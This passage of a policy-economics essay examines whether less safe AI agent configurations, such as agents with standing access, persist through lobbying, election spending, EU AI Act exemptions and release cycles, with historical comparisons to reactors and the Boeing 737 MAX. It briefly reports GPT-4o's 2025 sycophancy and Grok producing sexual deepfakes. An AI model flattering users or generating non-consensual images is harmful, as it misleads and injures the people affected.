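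In this model, the policymaker uses a strict standard. A firm may therefore support tough-looking regulation because it can comply and its rival can't. Whether the standard makes the product safer depends on what it measures.

### Firms that lobby keep lobbying

There is better evidence on who lobbies than on whether they succeed. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2011) followed 3,260 listed American companies from 1998 to 2006. Only 10 per cent lobbied the federal government at any time in those years. A company that lobbied in one year had a 92 per cent chance of lobbying in the next, and in a typical year 96 per cent of lobbying spending came from companies that had lobbied the year before.

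Large firms have lasting reasons to lobby, so their continued lobbying alone is weak evidence that starting is difficult. But Kerr and colleagues found that, after accounting for other factors, the effort and expense of starting also contributed to this persistence. A firm has to learn the disclosure laws, teach its lobbyists about the business and find allies. When the limit on visas for skilled foreign workers fell sharply in 2004, companies that already lobbied on other subjects shifted effort to visas, but hardly any other companies started lobbying in response.

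A software company that already has lobbyists in Washington could similarly add agent permissions to their list of issues. A start-up selling a safer agent would have to set up a lobbying operation first, and might go bankrupt before it got a meeting. These figures predate modern AI companies, and they show only that the same firms keep lobbying, not that the firms get what they want.

### Election money in 2026

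AI companies and their investors entered American elections on a large scale in 2026, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. The two main networks are opposed: Leading the Future wants a national framework instead of a patchwork of state AI rules, while Public First wants stricter oversight. Leading the Future's donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First's political committee, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

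NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these results for the November congressional elections, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

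Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. Only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The groups concentrated on primaries, in which parties choose their candidates.

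The most expensive of these contests involved Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress. A committee in Leading the Future's network spent $8.3 million against him. A committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him, and he lost by 35 per cent to 39, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, citing a count by CNBC. The side that spent less won, so the result is weak evidence that money decided the race. Other politicians may still have concluded that writing an AI law attracts well-funded opponents.

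The victory also caused problems for the winners. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, NDTV Profit reports. In South Carolina, two committees spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but publicly supported state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed.

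Callander's list includes public sympathy as well as money, and the industry had little public sympathy. Two thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against technology companies, won both houses of Congress. The economy and the president's popularity presumably also affected the congressional result, so it can't be read as a vote on AI alone. But voters replaced many of the policymakers whom the industry's donors had backed, a possibility that Coate and Morris left out.

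The industry was also divided. In 2026 one leading AI company financed candidates whom the president and investors of another were paying to defeat, and the side that favoured stricter rules spent more. Callander would like regulators to keep the industry divided, and the few large losers Olson describes are most powerful when they want the same thing.

Callander cited the cryptocurrency industry as a warning because it became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. Its main super PAC spent $166 million in 2026. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes a crypto-funded super PAC as one of that year's big losers. Two elections don't establish a trend, but they suggest that an industry can lose political strength while it keeps spending heavily.

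### The attempt to override state laws

By the end of November 2026, the industry and its allies had spent more than a year seeking *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law, to stop American states from making their own AI rules. The case for it is partly practical. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told a conference on 1 December that some state laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do so (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also argued that inconsistent rules are hardest on small firms, and a start-up with a safer agent might well agree.

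Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" laws from certain broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override some state requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute.

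State governments have not always yielded to industry lobbying. The trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA estimates that if Congress overrode the state laws, the federal budget would be better off by about $600 billion in total by the end of 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would bring in more tax, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

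Colorado is the clearest success for opponents of state rules. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The order of events fits the idea that pressure from a company can weaken a safety rule, but it doesn't show how much of the change was due to xAI, the federal government, or Colorado legislators who had their own doubts.

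The main bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would allow stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, who had not yet agreed to the changes.

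Passing such a law is much harder than stopping one. A bill must pass both houses, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, and then needs the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed to the 60-vote threshold after the election. The Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of it. An industry that has lost an election may therefore still be able to block new federal rules, although the same obstacles make it hard for the industry to get a federal law that overrides state laws.

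### Against any rule, or for one configuration

None of this lobbying is obviously on behalf of a particular configuration. One test is whether a firm with a safer design would have the same reason to lobby. A vendor whose agents use temporary credentials may dislike fifty sets of reporting requirements just as much as a vendor whose agents have standing access. But the two would disagree about a standard that required agents to run overnight without renewing their permission, because it would exclude the vendor that uses temporary credentials.

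Vendors who oppose all rules can still preserve a less safe configuration. When outsiders bear most of the harm, a safer agent may need a rule to outcompete less safe ones. Vendors who block every rule then keep standing access on the market without having to defend it. In Coate and Morris's model, the "permissive rule" could be the absence of a rule, or an exemption for products already on sale.

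But it matters which rules the vendors block. The FRONTIER Act mostly governs what developers must disclose and who may check it, and applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company could publish its risks, undergo an audit, report every incident and still sell agents with standing access. Disclosure might eventually lead to a ban or to lawsuits, so blocking a disclosure law protects a design at most indirectly.

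Some of California's 2026 laws come closer to regulating an AI configuration. One requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, and another prohibits addictive features on covered platforms for users under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. These laws affect engagement tactics that some companies depend on for revenue, but the companies' stake did not prevent Governor Gavin Newsom from signing both. He also signed a law restricting employers' use of automated decisions about discipline and dismissal, over the opposition of the state's main business lobby.

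OpenAI has publicly supported some regulation. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for recognising independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported both and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the two laws because it feared a separate Californian regime.

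The two laws don't require AI companies to have an audit, but a company that has one may find it easier to limit its legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Supporting the laws therefore placed little burden on OpenAI. The mandatory federal rules it requested could be more burdensome, depending on what they contain. Meanwhile, its president had given $25 million to the network that opposes state regulation, which conflicted with the company's stated policy.

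Anthropic's spending shows its commitment to state rules more clearly. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote one of California's main AI laws, and he won a seat in Congress. This is evidence that AI companies don't always use their money to resist regulation. Anthropic may want stricter rules because it thinks AI is dangerous, because it already meets them and some rivals don't, or for both reasons. The model by Callander and colleagues gives a reason to take the second motive seriously, but a rule that helps one company can also make everybody safer.

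Technical standards may influence the choice between configurations more than any of these laws. Under AB 1405, auditors must file operating procedures that refer to applicable standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), so whoever writes those standards helps decide what an auditor checks. In an essay on AI safety standards, O’Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe how standards usually enter law in the United States. Industry experts converge on certain practices, a private body turns some of them into a formal standard, and a law or regulation then refers to it. In the European Union, legislators often pass a general requirement first and leave standards bodies to fill in the details.

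O'Keefe and colleagues warn that industry employees are heavily represented in standards bodies, which increases the risk that firms will shape the standards to suit themselves. They give no figure for industry's share of the seats, and even a high share would show only that vendors had the opportunity to protect a configuration. Companies also supply these bodies with much of their technical knowledge, and the better-run bodies have rules on balance, consensus and appeals.

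The essay also notes that standard-setting inherently favors uniformity over experiment. A committee might write standing access into a standard for connecting agents to business software simply because most existing products work that way. To find out whether vendors had pushed for this, a researcher would need to use the drafts, comments and votes to check whether firms that earned more from standing access were more likely to oppose a version requiring temporary credentials.

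## Fast-changing products compared with durable goods

A favourable standard would do vendors little good if they soon stopped selling the products it protects. Premise 5 is that product turnover does not undo the lock-in. The argument against it is that AI companies replace their models within months, so each release is a chance to change course. They are rebuilding part of the product anyway, which makes a change cheaper, and their customers already expect some disruption. If people learned in 2027 that a configuration was dangerous, vendors could remove it by 2028. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, lasts for decades, and its owner can't get a safer design without building another reactor.

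The argument is right about the speed of releases. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists six versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus released between May 2025 and May 2026, about one every ten weeks. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in less than nine months.

But premise 5 is about configurations, and the hypothetical vendor could replace its agent's language model every ten weeks without changing the standing grant of access.

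### The life of a configuration

Suppose, as an invented illustration, that a vendor releases a new version every six months, and that each version keeps the configuration with probability c, the carry-over rate. The configuration then has a chance of

c²ᵗ

of surviving t years, and it lasts 1/(1 − c) releases on average.

| Carry-over rate | Chance of surviving ten years (20 releases) | Average life |
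|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 5 years |
| 95% | 36% | 10 years |
| 99% | 82% | 50 years |

Under the same simplifying assumptions, a new power plant with a forty-year life is certain to be standing in ten years, even if its owner no longer wants it. The software is much easier to correct than the plant if its carry-over rate is 95 per cent, but at 98.75 per cent its configuration lasts forty years on average, as long as the plant.

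A plant may still be running after ten years only because its owner has already paid for it. But sunk investment in the original product is a poor explanation for a vendor keeping a less safe configuration through 20 releases, since each release was a chance to drop it.

More frequent releases help only if each one is a real opportunity to change the configuration. A new version every ten weeks would mean about 50 releases in ten years, and a configuration with a carry-over rate of 95 per cent would have only an 8 per cent chance of surviving them all. But frequent releases usually change less. If the vendor split each half-yearly release into six monthly ones and did the same work overall, the carry-over rate per release would rise to about 99.1 per cent, and the ten-year chance would still be 36 per cent. The configuration's survival depends on how often somebody reconsiders it, and version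 numbers are a poor guide to that.

An average carry-over rate can also mislead. Suppose half of all configurations carry over 99.9 per cent of the time, because a vendor's revenue depends on them, and the other half carry over 90 per cent of the time. The average is still about 95 per cent, but 55 per cent of the configurations survive ten years, compared with 36 per cent if they all carried over at the average rate. Nearly nine in ten of the survivors are the ones that bring in revenue. In this example, rapid turnover mostly removes the configurations that firms had little reason to keep.

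Safeguards can also be lost at each release. A safeguard with a 95 per cent chance of being carried over to each new release has a 36 per cent chance of lasting ten years, the same as a dangerous feature with that rate. OpenAI lost a safeguard this way in April 2025, when its update to GPT-4o weakened the reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. If safeguards cost money and less safe features earn it, rapid turnover could make products more dangerous.

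### Why new versions resemble old ones

Compatibility is probably the most common reason for a high carry-over rate. If a new version of an agent refused permanent credentials, it would break customers' connectors and stop their overnight jobs. A vendor that wants customers to upgrade will therefore keep accepting permanent credentials, and the safer setting may become an option that few people turn on.

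Developers also reuse code and training data, because starting again would be slow and the old material contains fixes for thousands of small problems. But a company that trains each new model on the same user ratings also rewards the same behavior each time.

Customers' expectations influence new versions through testing. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that providers may test a new version before release by moving some users of the current product to it and comparing the results, or by giving selected business customers a private preview. The testers are therefore mostly people who chose the old version and arranged their work around it, and customers who left because the agent had too much access aren't included.

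The revenue model may matter most. The hypothetical vendor charges for tasks its agent completes unattended, whichever language model the agent uses, so whoever plans the next version will still see approval steps as lost sales.

CERRE's classification of changes to AI systems distinguishes changes to the model itself, the surrounding system (such as tools and prompts), safeguards (such as filters), and human oversight and responsibility. A company can replace the model without changing the other three, so standing access, which belongs to the surrounding system, and a habit of not checking payments, which belongs to human oversight, can both remain.

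The best evidence for the optimists is the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which reduced sycophancy in a single release, although OpenAI then gave paying users the old model back for six months. The sycophancy was in the model itself, so replacing the model could fix it. One success can't establish how often less safe configurations carry over from one release to the next, and nobody appears to have measured this for AI. A researcher could measure it by recording the default permissions of a few dozen agents at each release and counting how often they changed.

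### How long each layer lasts

Of the products compared here, AI models hold the lead for the shortest time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led Epoch's index of AI capabilities for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead changed 17 times after February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

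A model can stay available long after better ones are released. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for 21 months. OpenAI was still offering it to paying users after releasing GPT-5.2, which scored 154 on Epoch AI's index, against 129 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. But a provider can retire a model quickly once it decides to. Anthropic, for example, promises business customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. A customer with two months to switch has a strong reason to change the model's name in the settings and leave everything else as it was.

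Protocols last longer. The Model Context Protocol dates only from November 2024, but for remote connections it relies on OAuth, a standard way for a program to access somebody's account without the password. OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012. It lets a service issue a credential that expires within minutes, but also a second credential that the program can use to keep getting new ones. Vendors can therefore use OAuth to build either temporary or standing access, and its long life hasn't forced anybody to choose the less safe option.

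Customers' workflows can last even longer, because they continue until someone makes the effort to reorganise them. In the mid-2020s, the US Internal Revenue Service still kept individual taxpayers' records on a system it began building in the 1960s. Few companies will run the same AI agent for sixty years, but a company that has dismissed the clerks who approved payments can't restore human approval by installing an update.

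Chips last for years rather than months. In its annual report for 2024, Amazon cut the expected life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. In the same report, Amazon estimates a life of up to forty years for buildings. These are accounting estimates, and a company may keep using a chip after writing off its cost.

Data centre financing can mix short and long commitments. In October 2025 Meta announced a $27 billion joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl for a data centre in Louisiana. Meta's initial lease is for four years, with options to extend, but the bonds financing the project reportedly run until 2049. Investors will want somebody to be using the building long after today's AI models have been replaced.

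Laws governing technology can change quickly, as the European Union's AI Act did. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. The European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025. Legislators agreed on the changes on 7 May 2026 (Caroli, 2026, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*), and the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Caroli, who helped to negotiate the original Act, writes that the amendments responded to industry demands.

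The same amendments also ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, which suggests that legislators can move quickly even when companies aren't asking for a delay. Parliament and the member states added the ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal, after xAI's chatbot Grok generated millions of sexual deepfakes the previous winter. It applies from 2 December 2026. A visible scandal can evidently produce a new rule within a year, at least when few respectable firms depend on the product.

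### Which layers give firms a reason to lobby

Marceau and Smart (2002), in *Corporate Lobbying and Commitment Failure in Capital Taxation*, model how durable investment affects lobbying. Firms invest, then lobby over taxes, and can adjust their investment afterwards only at a cost. Without lobbying, the government would tax industries with sunk capital, such as mining, more heavily because that capital can't move away. But the owners of sunk capital also have the most reason to lobby. They can't easily avoid a tax increase by investing elsewhere, and competitors can't easily enter the industry and erode the benefit of a tax cut.

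The model's tax on an industry is

t = R + [(μ − β − α)/μ] · p/η.

R is the part of the tax that doesn't depend on how sunk the industry's capital is, and p is the price that producers receive. η measures how readily supply responds to price in the short run, so it is low for an industry with sunk capital. The government puts a weight of μ on each unit of revenue and β on owners' profits for their own sake, and lobbying adds α to the weight on profits.

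This invented example compares a sunk industry (η = 0.5) with a flexible one (η = 5), holding μ = 1.2, β = 0.9 and p = 10 fixed for simplicity.

| | Sunk industry | Flexible industry |
|---|---|---|
| Tax without lobbying (α = 0) | R + 5 | R + 0.5 |
| Tax with lobbying (α = 0.6) | R − 5 | R − 0.5 |

In Marceau and Smart's model, the sunk industry is the more heavily taxed of the two without lobbying. Lobbying makes it the more lightly taxed if the politician is sensitive enough to contributions (α + β > μ). They point out that the American tax code favours oil and gas, mining and real estate, which fits this result, but they don't test the model statistically.

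Industries with sunk capital invest less than flexible ones even when they face lower taxes, because their political contributions cost them more than the tax breaks are worth. If all industries have equally sunk capital, their lobbying can cancel out and leave them all poorer.

The model is about taxes, but its reasoning suggests that data centres create larger political stakes than language models do. Coate and Morris's result, in which an old policy affects a new one only if moving is costly, supports this conclusion. If a rule reduces demand, a company that rents computing power by the month can cut its order, but the data centre's owner still has to repay its lenders.

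A durable asset doesn't necessarily favour a less safe configuration, though. The chips that run an agent with standing access can run one with temporary credentials just as well. Their owner has good reason to fight a tax on data centres or a limit on electricity use, but no obvious reason to care how soon an agent's credentials expire. An investment creates a stake in a particular configuration only if it is hard to recover and would be worth less under the alternative.

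Data centres could meet that condition indirectly, through the amount of work they do. A hypothetical owner earns $100 million a year from running agents and owes its lenders $85 million. If approval steps reduced the agents' work by a fifth, its revenue would fall to $80 million and it couldn't pay. It would have a strong reason to oppose approval steps, even though its equipment would work with them. If the safer arrangement instead had a second model check every action, the agents would need more computing power, and the same owner might lobby for it. So a rule's effect on demand for computing is a better guide to the owner's position than the age of the building.

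Customers' workflows may create more persistent support for a configuration. A customer that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI working unattended would lose that investment if a rule required human approval, whichever model or data centre it used. Customers are numerous and harder to organise than a few vendors, but many already belong to trade associations.

### Social media feeds

Social media offers a longer record of software that changes constantly while the revenue model stays the same. Facebook's engineers have been altering the software that ranks its news feed since the feed was introduced in 2006. For most of that time, the software has ranked posts largely by how likely each user is to react to them. Advertising provided about 98 per cent of the revenue of Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2023, and the company can generally show more advertisements when users spend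 more time in the feed.

In 2018 Facebook substantially changed its ranking formula to favour posts that would prompt interaction between people. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from internal documents, that the company's own researchers had found that the new formula rewarded outrage. They proposed to stop boosting posts that the software predicted people would reshare in long chains. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was unwilling to extend the change if it would greatly reduce the interaction that the formula was meant to produce, which was the company's main measure of success.

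Another internal experiment supports the company's side. In 2018 Facebook turned off ranking for a small fraction of its users, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz reported in *Big Technology* in 2021. These users hid 50 per cent more posts, which suggests they liked the unranked feed less. They also saw more advertisements as they scrolled in search of something interesting, so ranking may have been less profitable in the short run.

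Meta later worked with outside academics on a larger test, which Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023. For three months around the 2020 American election, some Facebook and Instagram users were given a chronological feed. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content, and their political polarisation did not change significantly.

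The fall in use is consistent with platforms' argument that people prefer ranked feeds, but people can also spend time on things that annoy them, as the experiments with companion apps found. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested the platforms' argument in a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* study by asking Twitter users about posts that the ranking had picked for them. The algorithm amplified angry posts and hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it might also have shown them fewer opposing views.

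Social media feeds have continued to rank posts by engagement through years of revisions. Whether this is lock-in is less certain, because researchers disagree about whether a safer and similarly useful alternative exists. A chronological feed is evidently not a clear improvement. Ranking by stated preferences looks more promising, but a trial on one platform can't show how it would affect Meta's users or income.

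Governments have changed the options offered alongside the feed more than the feed itself. Since 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act has required very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Meta offered one, but its apps switched users back to the profiled feed each time they closed and reopened them. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice. In the United States, the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of what to show as protected expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), though it left open whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. California's 2026 law against addictive features covers only users under 16, so platforms can keep the same design for adults.

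### When a redesign ends a legal exemption

New safety rules often exempt products already on the market, out of fairness to people who invested under the old rules. For a reactor or a lift, the exemption at least ends when the machine wears out. Software doesn't wear out, so the law has to define when a changed product counts as a new one.

The EU does this in Article 111 of the AI Act. The amended article gives different exemptions to different kinds of system, according to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

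| System already on the market | What ends its exemption |
|---|---|
| High-risk by use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and on sale before 2 December 2027 | A significant change in its design after that date |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and on sale before 2 August 2028 | A significant change in its design after that date |
| High-risk and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or a significant change before then |
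| Generates text, images, audio or video, and on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 (for the duty to mark its output as artificial) |

None of these exemptions permits a practice that the Act bans outright. But a private company's hiring system has no final deadline to comply. Caroli says in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) that such a system "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless someone substantially alters it.

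The exemption also covers new sales. According to Recital 39 of the amending law, printed in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system may keep selling units of the same type and model without extra certification. Recitals don't bind courts, but courts use them to interpret the articles. For an online service, each new customer would presumably count as another unit. A less safe hiring system could then gain most of its customers after the deadline, under a rule meant to protect existing investment.

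Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the timetable encourages companies to release high-risk systems before the rules apply, since those systems would face the most obligations. The exemption gives developers another reason to release first, in addition to those that can already start a race between them. Soares doesn't report any company releasing a system early for this reason, and the deadline is still a year away.

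The outcome then depends on what counts as a significant change. Legislators wrote in recital 177 of the original Act that the term is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee in the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

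That definition fits an exempt system badly, because an exempt system never had a conformity assessment to serve as a baseline for comparison. CERRE notes the same problem with general-purpose AI systems. A regulator would have to reconstruct what the old design was and how risky it was, probably from the vendor's own records.

Under the rule of thumb in the European Commission's 2022 *Blue Guide* to EU product law, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Software updates can count as maintenance as long as they don't affect compliance. Draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies similar tests to software updates, such as whether an update makes a new kind of attack possible.

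CERRE applies the Act's definition of a substantial change to a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. If the retailer starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of candidates' videos, the change is probably substantial. Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might extend the system to all its jobs, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the score that a candidate needs. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one that significantly changes the system's accuracy. CERRE leaves these cases open and asks regulators for criteria and worked examples. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines.

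Replacing the model is the crucial case for the turnover argument. If a vendor updates its exempt system every six months, and each update has a 5 per cent chance of counting as a significant change, the exemption has a 60 per cent chance of lasting another five years. If the chance per update is 30 per cent, perhaps because regulators treat most new models as significant, the exemption has only a 3 per cent chance of lasting that long. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the guidelines could determine whether model retirements end many exemptions without further legislation or hardly any.

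The exemption can itself raise the carry-over rate. Suppose a safer design would cost a vendor €1 million to build and save it €3 million in claims. The vendor would normally make the change. But if the change also ended the exemption and added €4 million in compliance costs, the vendor would lose €2 million overall and would probably keep the old design. Under the *Blue Guide*'s rule of thumb, a change that only reduced risk might not count as substantial. However, the Act's definition covers changes in either direction, and CERRE's list of changes that could alter a system's risk includes new safety filters and new arrangements for human oversight. A vendor therefore can't be sure that adding an approval step would have no legal consequences.

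A system can also become more dangerous without any substantial change to it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate surgical patients' risk, and two others use its scores when they advise on anaesthetic doses and watch for complications after surgery. The maker of the first system retrains it on newer patients' data, as it had planned and declared. The update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but it also slightly changes what the scores mean, so the other two may work less well although nobody has changed them. An inspector who examined each system's history separately would find nothing that required a new assessment.

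Most of this would not apply to the invented vendor's agent. The Act's high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment, credit and education, and reconciling accounts isn't obviously one of them. If a customer built a tool on the agent to filter job applicants, the customer would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties itself. CERRE is less sure what happens when an agent with access to a company's systems starts doing such work without anyone having decided to use it that way.

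## Less safe technologies that stayed and others that were replaced

Something besides slow turnover must keep less safe technologies in use. Drivers use up a tank of petrol within weeks, while reactors and aircraft last for decades, yet Americans could buy leaded petrol for more than seventy years. A few well-documented cases suggest what else matters. The light-water nuclear reactor and the Boeing 737 stayed in use. Leaded petrol and ozone-depleting refrigerants largely disappeared, and chips replaced the magnetic stripe for most uses of American payment cards. In each case, it is useful to ask what the safer alternative was, who knew about it, who profited from the old technology, what a switch would cost them, how long any switch took and what prompted it.

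### Light-water reactors

Most reactors need a coolant to carry heat away and a moderator to slow neutrons so that they split more uranium. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Early alternatives used heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, or a graphite moderator with gas as the coolant. Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

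In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), Robin Cowan attributes light water's success largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early for submarines and spent heavily on developing it. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was entrenched. Governments and manufacturers then extended its lead. Under a 1958 agreement with Euratom, the European atomic energy community, the United States offered loans and fuel for American-type plants in Europe. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse sold utilities complete plants at fixed prices and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a better technology to spend money to enter such a market, but here the owners of the leading technology did so, with a design the navy had already paid to develop.

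Experts disagree about whether the rivals to light-water reactors were safer. Gans, drawing on Cowan, writes that heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs and were likely to be safer. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that path dependence kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents.

Reactor types are hard to rank by safety on physics alone. If a light-water reactor loses its water, it also loses its moderator and the chain reaction stops, but the fuel still produces heat and can melt, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979. In most heavy-water power reactors, boiling in the coolant speeds the chain reaction up, so they depend on fast shutdown systems. Graphite absorbs a lot of heat, which gives operators more time, but in 1957 an air-cooled graphite reactor at Windscale in England caught fire. The National Academies'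 *Nuclear Power* (1992) still had to develop its own criteria for comparing advanced designs.

Accident records also don't show whether heavy-water or light-water reactors are safer. Canada stayed with heavy water, and none of its power reactors has melted down. Four large light-water reactors have melted down, one at Three Mile Island and three at Fukushima, in very roughly 15,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, Canada's 800 or so reactor-years would produce about 0.2 meltdowns, so Canada would probably have had none even if the two designs were equally safe.

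France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969, and Britain's advanced gas-cooled programme ran into long delays. Defenders of light water can cite these outcomes as proof that it was the better technology. Cowan's account suggests instead that the rivals would have looked worse whatever their potential, because they had received far less development. Nobody can test how heavy water would have done with the navy funding that light water received in the 1950s.

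The case therefore fails the first test for lock-in, that a workable safer alternative exists. If heavy water was better in 1955, the second test is now the harder one, because a switch would require new fuel plants, new licences and retraining for an industry that has used light water for seventy years. That would make it semi-strong path dependence. After Three Mile Island, American utilities stopped ordering new reactors of any design. Much of their later electricity came from coal, whose smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so leaving a risky technology doesn't guarantee a move to a safer one.

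### The Boeing 737

The safer alternative is easier to identify for the 737, at least for its latest version, the MAX. American regulators certified the original 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. The MAX appealed to airlines largely because pilots of the previous version could fly it with little retraining. Retraining in simulators costs money and takes pilots off the schedule.

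The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports how much this appeal was worth to one customer. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots couldn't fly the old and new versions interchangeably. If regulators required more than ten hours of training, Boeing would also reimburse the direct expenses of the additional hours. The project's chief engineer told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

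This objective affected the aircraft's design. Boeing left out synthetic airspeed, which would have given pilots an extra check on their speed readings, partly because it might have led to a requirement for simulator training. Boeing also added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and let it act on data from one sensor although the aircraft had two. The company assumed that pilots did not need to know MCAS existed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about this test. In 2015 FAA staff expected other new systems to require simulator training, but the agency eventually approved a computer course of about two hours.

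A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly. Before the Lion Air crash, a repair shop had also returned the sensor to service with a 21-degree error, and the crew on the previous day's flight had regained control without recording how. Indonesian investigators also found that a warning that the sensors disagreed, which could have alerted the crew, didn't work on aircraft without an optional display. Boeing and the FAA at first put much of the blame on the pilots. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its accusation that industry had captured the FAA is a political judgement. The agreement with Southwest and the 2012 test are harder to dismiss because the evidence for them comes from the companies' own documents and letters.

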